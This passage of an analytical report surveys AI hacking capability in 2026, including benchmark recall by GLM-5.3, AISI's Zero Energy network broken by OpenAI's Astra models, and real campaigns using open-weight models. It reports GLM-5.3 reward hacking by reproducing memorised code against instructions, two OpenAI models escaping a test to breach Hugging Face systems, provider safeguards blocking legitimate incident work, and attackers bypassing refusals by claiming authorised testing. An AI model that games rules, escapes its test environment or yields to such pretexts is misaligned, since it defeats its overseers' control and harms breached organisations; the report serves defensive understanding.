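Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. The model often succeeded, but sometimes by recalling code from its training instead of analysing the code it was given. Irregular's researchers examined records of successful runs, with help from an AI agent, and found that such recall had contributed to about 80% of them.

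Popular open-source code is widely available online, so models' training data includes it, sometimes in many copies. A model that has memorized the original version of a file can compare it with the altered one and find the planted flaw by looking for what changed, even without understanding security. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because the original is stored in the model's weights.

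In some of the 80% of successes that involved recall, the remembered code gave the model an early clue. In others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so some of the 80% might have succeeded without it. But Irregular could count recall only where it left a trace in the record, so some of the remaining 20% may have depended on it too.

Those tests did not prohibit recall. In a separate set, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means earning a good mark while breaking a rule the mark was supposed to depend on. It warned that rewarding such answers during training may teach models to break instructions more often.

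Closed models also recall code in flaw-finding tests, according to Irregular, so GLM-5.3's scores are not the only ones to discount. Recall is a reason to distrust any claim of discovery based on flaws planted in well-known software. In real bug hunting, the flaw is usually in the original code, so a model that remembers the code perfectly also remembers the flaw, and comparing the code with its memory reveals nothing. Recall therefore helps much less in real bug hunting than in the test, and probably least with a company's private code, which the model has never seen.

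One exception is that maintainers publish their repairs, so a model may have memorised the repaired version of a program and be able to identify an older copy that lacks the repair. This does not help to discover new flaws, but many organisations are slow to update their software, and an attacker who can find old flaws in it may not need new ones.

CyberGym is open to the same problem. Z.ai removed the project histories from the task files and blocked nearly all websites so that GLM-5.3 couldn't look up the answers. Neither step could stop it from remembering a flaw that maintainers had discussed and repaired in public. ExploitBench is less exposed because it gives every model the repair from the start. But some exploits for its flaws are public, and a model could have learned from them. Cheng and colleagues describe one case that memory alone can't explain, in which Mythos Preview produced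 a more reliable exploit than any publicly known for the same flaw.

The best evidence that a model can discover flaws is that it has found some nobody knew about. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws that it says its GLM models found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. The list covers several models, so it doesn't show how many flaws GLM-5.3 found. Anthropic's researchers worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws, and in one session the model found several in a browser and combined them into a working exploit. GLM-5.3 evidently can discover flaws, but neither Z.ai's list nor Anthropic's sessions give a success rate, and the benchmarks that do give one probably overstate it.

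### Good exploits, few finished attacks

GLM-5.3's near-tie with Mythos Preview is compatible with its result of three scenarios out of thirteen, mainly because the two tests require different work. An ExploitBench attempt concerns one known flaw in one program and ends after 300 turns. In a CyScenarioBench attack, writing an exploit may be only one step among many. Irregular concluded that GLM-5.2's main weakness was sustaining a long attack, since its individual techniques were about as sophisticated as those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.3 has the same base model. Over many steps, a small difference in reliability at each step becomes a large one, as in the 31-step calculation for the Vals AI networks.

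Human help can make up for some of this weakness. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and the model combined them into an exploit. According to Kumari, this took eight hours of the model's time, $20.40 and 20 minutes of a person's attention. Working alone on Vals AI's networks, the same model had completed a fifth of the objectives. A skilled attacker who steps in at difficult moments may therefore get much more from these models than the scenario results suggest.

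Differences in scoring also explain part of the contrast. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench when Z.ai gave credit for partial progress, and 12% when Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CyScenarioBench gives no credit for an unfinished attack, so GLM-5.2 scored zero on it despite often completing the first stages. It would have scored above zero on Vals AI's networks, where each completed objective earns credit.

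The closed models in the two comparisons were also released about half a year apart. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, from April, while Irregular's figures set it beside GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, both from the autumn. Mythos Preview might also have completed only a few of the 13 scenarios. It would probably have done better than GLM-5.3, because it finished AISI's simulated network in some runs, but without a result on the same scenarios the size of the gap is unknown.

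Skill at writing exploits may not be what limits a model in an ordinary company network. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on Anthropic's unpublished exploit benchmark, yet a DeepSeek model, quite possibly the same one, completed 73% of the objectives in the Vals AI test. Many steps in an attack on such a network depend on passwords left in files, careless settings and flaws with known exploits. A persistent, well-organised model can complete many of these steps even if it could never take over a browser.

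## Zero Energy: a hardened network broken by OpenAI's newest models

AISI built its earlier ranges with a way in for the models to find. On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger protections and no planted route to the target. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the target in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in the summer, never reached it.

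### The network and the goal

Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate sections for office work, system administration and research. TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* explains that an intruder who controls the office computers doesn't automatically control the research systems. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, the company signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and the computers run software meant to block malicious programs.

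AISI spent five months building the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The models succeeded, so the network did have weaknesses, but the reviewers hadn't seen how an attacker could connect them.

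Each run began on a machine connected to the network, with no login details and no internet access. AISI told the model to obtain an administrator's credential for the Windows systems in the research section, gave it no hints, and counted a run as a success only if the model supplied the right credential. The run ended there, so the test doesn't show whether the models could also have stolen data or damaged the systems.

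### Twelve successes in twelve runs

| Model | Release | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The September date comes from *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them.

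Many headlines gave the time as five hours, which was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run (5 hours 18 minutes, about $50). Its slowest took nearly 59 hours, according to TecnoAndroid. The costs are estimates based on OpenAI's prices on 17 November. They exclude the computers that hosted the network and the system that monitored the models, which an attacker would not have to pay for.

When an attempt failed, both Astra models formed a hypothesis about why, designed an experiment to test it, and wrote or repaired the tools they needed. AISI said that they had "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research", according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and that it had not seen this before. That may be partly because the earlier ranges had planted routes. A model that can follow one has little need to do research, so some older models may have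 had more of this ability than AISI could observe.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* points out that no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April, and that GPT-6 Astra, which solved the much harder Zero Energy, came out only five months later.

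The result also bears on OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which OpenAI gives to a model that meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can write working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tests the second condition almost directly, and AISI said its findings supported the rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The first condition is less certain. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

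### How much the test conditions weaken the result

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, but GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages, so they probably don't explain why it failed where the Astra models succeeded. Lack of skill is a more likely reason than refusals, because AISI disabled the models' safeguards for the test. Refusals might still explain some of the difference, because Sol has refused most advanced hacking requests even without OpenAI's outside screening. The easier conditions matter much more for what the result implies about real companies.

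A router configuration error is the most serious problem for any claim about breaking in from outside. It let the models contact protected internal systems without first taking over one of the company's outward-facing computers, though they still had no passwords. AISI describes this as starting from a position of "assumed compromise", according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The error in effect removed the initial-access stage, so the result is evidence about what the models can do once they can reach the inside of a network.

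The Astra models still achieved a lot. Real attackers often start from a similar position after stealing a password or deceiving an employee, and The Last Ones also gives the model network access at the start. Real networks also contain unnoticed errors. But the error weakens the description of Zero Energy as a network without a prepared route, because its builders accidentally created part of one. AISI will correct the error in the next version and test models from both outside and inside the network. Until then, nobody can say how often the Astra models would have succeeded from outside.

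The lack of human or AI responders matters most for companies with good security teams. Automatic protection ran on the computers, but nobody investigated alerts, disconnected machines or changed passwords. The median run lasted more than 15 hours and included failed experiments, which would have given a team many chances to notice the attack. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said such attacks would be detectable but that this helps only if defenders react in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would fit into one night and its median run into a weekend, so a company that reads its alerts on Monday morning might learn of the attack too late.

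Other tests suggest that the Astra models didn't get better at evading defences. On Irregular's short evasion challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so evasion skill apparently doesn't explain why their results on Zero Energy were so different. GPT-6 Astra's advantage could be much smaller on a closely watched network.

The effect of the disabled Windows protections is harder to judge. AISI turned them off because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets out of reach of an intruder who has taken over a computer. The models were looking for a login secret, so turning off Credential Guard may have removed an obstacle, or it may have made no difference, depending on the routes they took.

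The older software probably matters less. The systems lacked security updates issued since the start of September, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the systems were at least ten weeks out of date. A company that installs updates within days would have fixed any holes those updates covered, but plenty of companies take longer.

Testing the models with their safeguards switched off doesn't weaken the finding about their ability, but the safeguards do limit who can use that ability. OpenAI released the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter protections and requires a separate check before anyone uses it for security work, according to Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026). An ordinary customer who gave it the same goal would very probably be refused. A test without safeguards is still the right one for a comparison with open-weight models.

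Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. These differences don't clearly make it easier to break into, because users and old systems give attackers many of their openings. The NCSC thinks the range is probably better protected than many real networks. Help Net Security reported that Haigh considered it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He also said the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

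AISI calls its results a floor, because better agent software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. This is a fair point about the models' skill, but it doesn't make up for the test's lack of responders, since a model that uses a larger budget also gives defenders more time to notice it.

### Why an easier range can hide the gap

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Zero Energy, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero. The two models looked nearly equal when Irregular ran them on a set of short simulated network attacks, where Astra succeeded in 100% of its attempts and Sol in 94%.

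This is a ceiling effect. A perfect score shows that a model can pass the test but not how far its ability exceeds what the test requires, and it limits the model's measured lead over others. If GPT-6 Astra had completed every objective in both Vals AI scenarios, it would have led DeepSeek by 27 points, and so would a far stronger model. GPT-6 Sol scored 81%, below the ceiling, so its measured eight-point lead over DeepSeek is not just an effect of an easy test. But the test had little room left to show how far OpenAI's best models were ahead.

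Exploit tests have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, and GLM-5.3 scored 54% in Z.ai's own run, so the test cannot show a lead of more than 46 points over GLM-5.3. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0%, according to OpenAI. Some of the drop may be because models are less likely to have seen recent flaws in training. Whether the gap is larger or smaller on the newer test won't be known until GLM-5.3 takes it.

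Planted routes may also narrow the gap because designers build them from techniques they know, most of which appear in public writing about security that any model could have learned from. A model that knows these techniques and keeps track of its work can get a long way. Vals AI's scenarios, with their fixed lists of objectives, probably have planted routes, and DeepSeek did well on them. Zero Energy requires a model to work out an attack that the network's designers did not foresee. This is a different skill, and open-weight models may be much further behind in it.

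Zero Energy has the opposite weakness, in that it can't show how much better one failing model is than another. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero, and so would a far worse model, because AISI reported only success or failure. Partial credit would help, but it is hard to award when nobody has planned a route through the network.

### No open-weight model has a published result

AISI tested three models on Zero Energy, all from OpenAI. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a result for an open-weight model or for any model from Anthropic or Google. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the evaluation showed the Astra models to be far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That is probably true, but it is based on comparing Mythos Preview's April result on The Last Ones with the Astra models'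 results on a different network.

The current open-weight models would very probably fail to break Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke it, although it had solved 30% of ExploitGym, compared with 12% for GLM-5.3 under somewhat different conditions. Kimi K3 finished even The Last Ones in only one of ten runs. DeepSeek's newest model is harder to predict, because it did well on Vals AI's networks but poorly at writing exploits.

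Cost is no reason to leave out open-weight models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At the price AISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro in July, that many tokens would cost about 87 cents. If an open-weight model at that price could solve Zero Energy, an attacker could make about 190 attempts for the price of one median GPT-6.2 Astra run.

### The NCSC's expectation for 2027

Haigh expects open-weight models that can hack about as well as Astra to become available during 2027. Help Net Security quotes him as reasoning that AISI's work suggests open-weight models lag the best closed ones by four to six months. *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题* (陈, 2026) adds that users may be able to bypass or remove such a model's safety limits.

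The forecast leaves more room than the lag alone would suggest. These are the dates that follow from different lags, including two that AISI measured outside the range Haigh gave:

| Lag | Where the figure comes from | Match for GPT-6 Astra | Match for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | Lower end of Haigh's range | Early January 2027 | Mid-March 2027 |
| 6 months | Upper end of Haigh's range | Early March 2027 | Mid-May 2027 |
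| 7 months | GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones | Early April 2027 | Mid-June 2027 |
| 10 months | Upper end of AISI's 2025 tests | Early July 2027 | Mid-September 2027 |

Every date falls in 2027. The forecast would fail because of late open-weight models only if they trailed GPT-6 Astra by about 16 months or more, far longer than any lag AISI has reported.

The forecast is weakest in assuming that past lags apply to this ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that its lags don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jumps. That warning applies even more here, because Astra's success on Zero Energy is a further jump beyond those. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits within about four months, which supports the forecast in one respect. But it completed three of the thirteen scenarios in Irregular's tests, which gives less reason to expect it to carry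 out a long attack soon.

So the forecast is more likely right than wrong, but "comparable" could mean several things. An open-weight model might solve Zero Energy once in ten runs, as Kimi K3 did with The Last Ones, long before it could solve it in every run, as Astra did.

AISI's planned repairs will also make the lag harder to measure. An open-weight model tested on the corrected Zero Energy in 2027 will face a harder network than Astra did, at least from the outside starting position. For a fair comparison, AISI will have to run the Astra models on the new version or keep a copy of the old one.

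## Open models on live networks: a bug-hunting contest, defenders and criminals

Testers built every network described so far, and most of those networks contained a route the model could find. The owner of a real system tries to leave no route, and may be watching for intruders. But real systems are numerous and often badly maintained, so an attacker who fails against one can try another. GLM-5.2 stalled a third of the way through AISI's simulated network and completed none of Irregular's scenarios. Yet within a few months it had helped a company win a bug-hunting contest and helped attackers, probably spies, break into real organisations.

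### Tenzai's first place on HackerOne

HackerOne is a platform where organisations invite outside hackers to look for flaws in their systems and pay for the flaws they report. Metz reports in the New York Times article *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the Israeli security company Tenzai entered a three-month contest there in the summer of 2026 and won it with open-weight models from Z.ai. The targets were live networks belonging to government agencies, banks, hotels, airlines and other businesses.

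The contest was HackerOne's leaderboard, where Tenzai ranked first for the third quarter, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS in *중 개방형 AI모델 쓴 보안업체, 해커 경쟁서 1위*. The leaderboard ranks hackers by reputation, which they build by reporting flaws that the owners of the affected systems accept as real. It rewards volume as well as difficulty, so many ordinary flaws can be worth more than one brilliant find. This suits a cheap model that can run day and night. In 2025 the security company XBOW reached the top of the American leaderboard with an automated hacker that had submitted more than 1,000 reports in a few months, according to TechRepublic's *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne’s Leaderboard*.

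It is less clear whom Tenzai beat. HackerOne now separates individual researchers from "AI-powered collectives" on the leaderboard. If Tenzai came first among the collectives, its rivals were mostly other companies with AI agents, and the result is little evidence of how it compares with human hackers. Metz describes the contest as a proving ground for Claude and GPT too, so some rivals probably used American models. But the ranking compares teams, so it doesn't show how much of a team's success came from its model rather than its software, staff or choice of targets.

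Before Tenzai turned to GLM, its agent did better than 99% of 125,000 human participants in six competitions made up of hacking puzzles. It used tailored OpenAI and Anthropic models, at a cost of $5,000, according to OODA Loop's *This Startup's AI Beat 99% of Humans in Six Elite Hacking Competitions*. SBS reported that Tenzai said it used GLM-5.2 for the HackerOne contest. This is consistent with the release dates, since Z.ai released GLM-5.2 two weeks before the quarter began, while the weights of GLM-5.3 appeared with only five weeks left.

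It is uncertain how much Tenzai's own people did, but other companies' experience offers some guidance. XBOW said its findings were fully automated, though its staff reviewed them before submission because HackerOne's rules at the time required it. According to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, an NYU associate professor and one of XBOW's leaders, credited its success to conventional programs that check each finding, and warned against trusting a language model when it reports a flaw. PentesterLab (2026) drew a similar lesson from another team's "hackbot": most of the work was building the software around the model, which kept it logged in, chose its targets and checked its conclusions. The team built that software by repeatedly noticing where the agent behaved unlike a real hacker. Tenzai's win is therefore better evidence of what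 a specialist company can do with GLM-5.2 than of what someone who simply downloads the model can do.

*中國開源模型奪駭客競賽冠軍 資安巨頭示警大規模攻擊威脅* (商傳媒, 2026) reports that Pavel Gurvich, who runs Tenzai, said open-weight models cost far less than the leading closed ones and have far fewer guardrails. The article confuses Tenzai with Tenable, an American security company, so its details may be unreliable. Neither it nor SBS gives a total cost. At the prices AISI used, GLM-5.2 cost about half as much as Anthropic's Opus for the same amount of text. If six competitions cost $5,000 with American models, halving the bill would have mattered little to a company that also pays researchers, so fewer refusals may well have been the bigger attraction.

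The contest also tested only part of an intrusion. A bug hunter normally stops after proving that a flaw is real, but an intruder has to go on to other machines. AISI's simulated networks start roughly where the bug hunter stops, so GLM-5.2 could do very well on HackerOne and still do poorly on The Last Ones. The owners had also invited the hackers in, so they had less reason to remove Tenzai from their systems.

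### When a cheap model is good enough

XBOW's research from August 2026 helps explain how a model well below the best could win. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reports that GLM-5.2 was one of several mid-priced models that performed strongly on many hacking tasks. Six months earlier, such models had struggled with moderately complex work, so giving them more time helped little. According to Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, by August they could use the extra time and sometimes overtook the strongest models as a result.

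XBOW also found that access to a running website helped models more than access to its source code. GPT-5.5 without the code did better than the older GPT-5 with it. A running website responds to each attempt, so a model can use the result to adjust the next one. Real websites provide this feedback just as simulated ones do, and a cheap model can make many attempts at low cost.

But persistence isn't always enough. PentesterLab describes a test by Eddie Zhang in which an autonomous hacking tool searched for almost 12 hours and missed a then-unpublished flaw in a program for managing network addresses. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates a problem with the leaderboard, which shows what hackers found but not what they missed. Testers can count the misses on a simulated network with planted flaws, but not on a live network, where nobody knows how many flaws there are.

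### Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2

According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill*, two OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test in July 2026 and broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and later brought in outside groups to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

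Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared five days before OpenAI identified the attacker. Hugging Face's staff had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. They first tried leading models through commercial services. The work meant submitting many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

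The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished an analysis in hours that they said would usually take days. Running it there also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, and it didn't say in its account how accurate GLM-5.2's analysis was. The refusals are easy to believe, though. Krell, an analyst at the security company Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models' guardrails increasingly blocked legitimate work on attack code. Hugging Face probably lost little quality by switching. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that the companies Graphistry and Semgrep had found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws.

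Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised organisations that, before an incident happens, they should choose and check a model they can run on their own machines. The advice is reasonable, but Hugging Face is unusually well placed to follow it. A small company would have to rent machines large enough to run GLM-5.2, and would then lose some of the privacy that Hugging Face gained.

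### Forum talk and vendors' warnings

Within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, criminal hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around its refusals, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios. Some said they only had to claim they wanted to protect their own company. Others had persuaded the model to explain how to bypass its own limits. These posts are good evidence of interest, but people boast on forums, and getting a model to answer forbidden questions doesn't mean anyone has used it to break into a network.

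Security companies' warnings go further. Travis Lanham of Armadin told Axios that GLM-5.2 could help attackers move through a network as an elite human team would. That seems too strong, given that GLM-5.2 stalled early on The Last Ones. Roye Bass of Halcyon predicted more modestly that criminals who now buy malicious chatbots and stolen access keys could build their own tools from GLM-5.2 for phishing emails and fraud. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) found that underground markets already sold altered models and AI-powered hacking services. The security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have a reason to stress the danger, though that doesn't make them wrong.

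Baker and Gurvich disagree about what holds attackers back. In June, Baker said that much of the AI-made attack code researchers had seen wasn't very good, and that attackers lacked the skill to use AI at the scale they wanted. In November, Gurvich argued that motive and cost, not skill, now limited attackers. He pointed to a program newly published on GitHub that links AI models into an automated attack tool. Both could have been right when they spoke, since stronger models and better agent software appeared in the five months between. The two best-documented campaigns partly support both views.

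### A DeepSeek agent that broke into nothing

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the first campaign to a Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai, in southern China. The operator ran a DeepSeek model in an agent program and sent it instructions through Telegram. In a May 2026 session, the agent looked for systems with a known flaw, downloaded someone else's published attack code, and tried it. When that failed, the agent surveyed ten families of products without further instructions and picked a more widely used one.

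The second product was running on about 25,000 systems in China. The agent sampled roughly 100, checked the versions on about 40 and found three that were out of date. It got into none of them, because the flaw could only be exploited with a setting they didn't use. Unit 42 considered this a narrow failure, since weaker settings would have let the agent in. That may be right, but the agent chose a flaw whose requirements its targets didn't meet, and it noticed only after it had started probing them.

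The operator also attacked systems by hand, and at this stage was clearly more successful than the agent. Unit 42 confirmed that the operator had stolen data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems.

The operator used DeepSeek through the company's own online service rather than downloading the weights. DeepSeek could therefore have monitored the requests or closed the account, as a provider of closed models can. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed belonged to the campaign. In this case, the difference between the two companies came from how they ran their services, not from DeepSeek's open weights.

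### Ten organisations breached with GLM and DeepSeek

The second campaign did far more harm. In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access to systems or took data at 10, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026). The targets included chip industry suppliers, defence bodies and human rights groups. The findings come from Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). Unit 42 has moderate confidence that this was intelligence collection linked to China, so the campaign is only weak evidence about ordinary crime.

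The attackers used Cairn, free agent software intended for security testing. Thirteen operations used GLM-5.2, eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used DeepSeek V4 Pro. The attackers often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. They also told the models that every job was authorised security testing, and neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused.

Cairn logged access to more than a million member records at an American teachers' union. The attackers guessed a working password at a semiconductor company and created new administrator accounts. At a standards body, they could log in as any customer, and they overwrote a live ballot document. Most of these serious breaches involved websites, user accounts and cloud services. Help Net Security's account has little about movement from machine to machine inside a company, which is what The Last Ones and the harder Vals AI scenario test.

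The flaws were familiar, including weak passwords, faulty login checks and published bugs that nobody had fixed. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks and the range of targets, but not the sophistication of the techniques. One person or a small team apparently attacked 19 organisations within two weeks. The attacks fit Gurvich's argument well, because a short instruction was often enough. But one task already included a supplier's remote-access addresses, group names and shared passwords, so somebody had collected these beforehand.

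### Why attackers can make do with older models

These cases fit Wired's finding that criminals often use older models, both open and closed. The attackers who used Cairn ran more of their operations on GLM-5.2 than on any other model, although the weights of GLM-5.3 became available during the campaign. They seem to have tried the cheaper DeepSeek model first and switched to V4 Pro when they couldn't break into a target. The operator in Zhuhai had set up OpenAI's agent software with GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.5 was already available.

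These attackers had little need for the best model, because old flaws and weak passwords were enough. For such attacks, the lag of four to seven months matters less than whether open-weight models are good enough, and against many poorly protected organisations they evidently already are. The lag still matters for well-protected targets, where an attacker may need a new exploit or a long, careful route through the network.

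Nobody can tell from the public evidence what share of criminals uses open-weight models. Developers of closed models can report the misuse they find in their own records, but they have no such records for models that criminals run privately. Counts of known cases will therefore tend to overstate the share of closed models. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* cites an October report by the security company TrendAI, which found that Chinese developers were producing more capable models that people can run locally. This finding shows that criminals could use such models, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

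### Failed attempts, alerts and human skill

The two campaigns had very different success rates. The operator in Zhuhai attacked more than 460 targets by various methods, and Unit 42 confirmed 14 successes, about 3%. The attackers using Cairn succeeded at 10 of 19 organisations, or 53%. The models may account for part of the difference, but the two figures also count different things. The first mostly counts single systems, while the second counts organisations, which have many systems, and an intruder needs to breach only one of them. If each system had an independent 3% chance of being breached, an organisation with 25 systems would have a 53% chance of at least one breach.

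Neither rate is likely to be typical. Investigators study the campaigns they happen to discover, and a campaign that achieves nothing may go unnoticed. Unit 42 learned so much about the operator in Zhuhai only because the agent accidentally published the operator's files, including attack programs, target lists and access keys. The operator had also deleted a list of further targets, so even the 3% rate is uncertain.

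Whether defenders notice such attacks in time is even harder to measure. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish, but Dekel and Fakterman (2026) found in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* that attackers' agents used standard tools and left distinctive traces. Both can be true, because traces help only if someone looks at them soon enough. CyberScoop reported that in one case Palo Alto Networks investigated, an attacker's agents exploited 50 applications and other weaknesses across a company in less than ten hours. After its own breach, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

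A skilled user clearly added something in each case, but how much is unknown. The operator in Zhuhai succeeded by hand and failed with the agent, Tenzai supplied its own software, and the attackers who used Cairn added a package of hacking techniques that the public version lacks. Measuring the effect of skill would require giving the same model and targets to beginners and experts, and comparing both groups with the model working alone.

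## Restricted access as a head start for defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI expected other developers to match their best hacking models soon. They restricted access so that defenders could repair important software first.

The argument appeared in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source groups.

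The old flaws are the best reason to take this plan seriously. If reviewers had missed a flaw for 27 years, attackers had quite possibly missed it too, and fixing it before they had a similar model would stop them from ever using it. OpenAI made a similar argument for Daybreak in August, saying it wanted trusted defenders to have its models "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale".

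For this to work, several things have to be true:

- The lead over freely available models lasts long enough to be useful.
- Defenders use it to repair flaws as well as find them, and users install the repairs.
- Organisations outside the programme also become safer, since attackers can choose whom to attack.

### How long the lead lasted

In April, Logan Graham of Anthropic estimated that such abilities would become widespread in six months to two years. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor estimated that open-weight models would have them in about six months, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Wired reported the Vals AI test seven months after the launch, near the short end of Graham's range.

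The Vals AI result doesn't show that an open-weight model has reached Mythos Preview's level, though. The coverage has no score for Mythos Preview on either network, and GPT-6 Sol, which DeepSeek nearly matched, is a newer model from another company. DeepSeek might do better than Mythos Preview there, or much worse. Other tests allow a more direct comparison:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Open-weight model |
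| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones, average step of 32 | 22 | 17 (Kimi K3, July) |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 (Kimi K3, July) |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 56 of 410 | 50 of 410 (GLM-5.3, September) |
| Vals AI's two networks | Not reported | 73% (DeepSeek, November) |

The figures for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones come from AISI, as cited in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). The five-step difference in the averages is better evidence of a gap than the difference between three finishes and one. Kimi K3's average was closer to Claude Opus 4.6's 16 steps.

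The lead in writing exploits had more or less disappeared by 25 August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. That was about four and a half months after the launch, sooner than either Graham or Stamos expected. No published result shows that an open-weight model has caught up with Mythos Preview in attacking whole networks.

The larger size of closed models had been one reason to expect a longer lead. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* estimated that the leading closed models had 3 to 5 trillion parameters and the largest open ones around 1 trillion, and guessed that Mythos was about twice as large as Opus. These estimates were rough, but GLM-5.3 is smaller than even those open models, so a much smaller model can evidently write exploits about as well.

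The lead was also shorter for organisations that joined late. Partners who started in March had more than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants and extended coverage to industries including power, water and health care. These new participants had twelve weeks. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

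The closed models kept improving, so approved defenders got a new lead with each release. GPT-6 Astra, from September's generation of models, broke into AISI's hardened network, and the NCSC doesn't expect an open-weight equivalent until 2027. Restricting access still gives defenders a head start with the newest abilities, though apparently one of only a few months.

### Thirteen members against 267 Chinese firms

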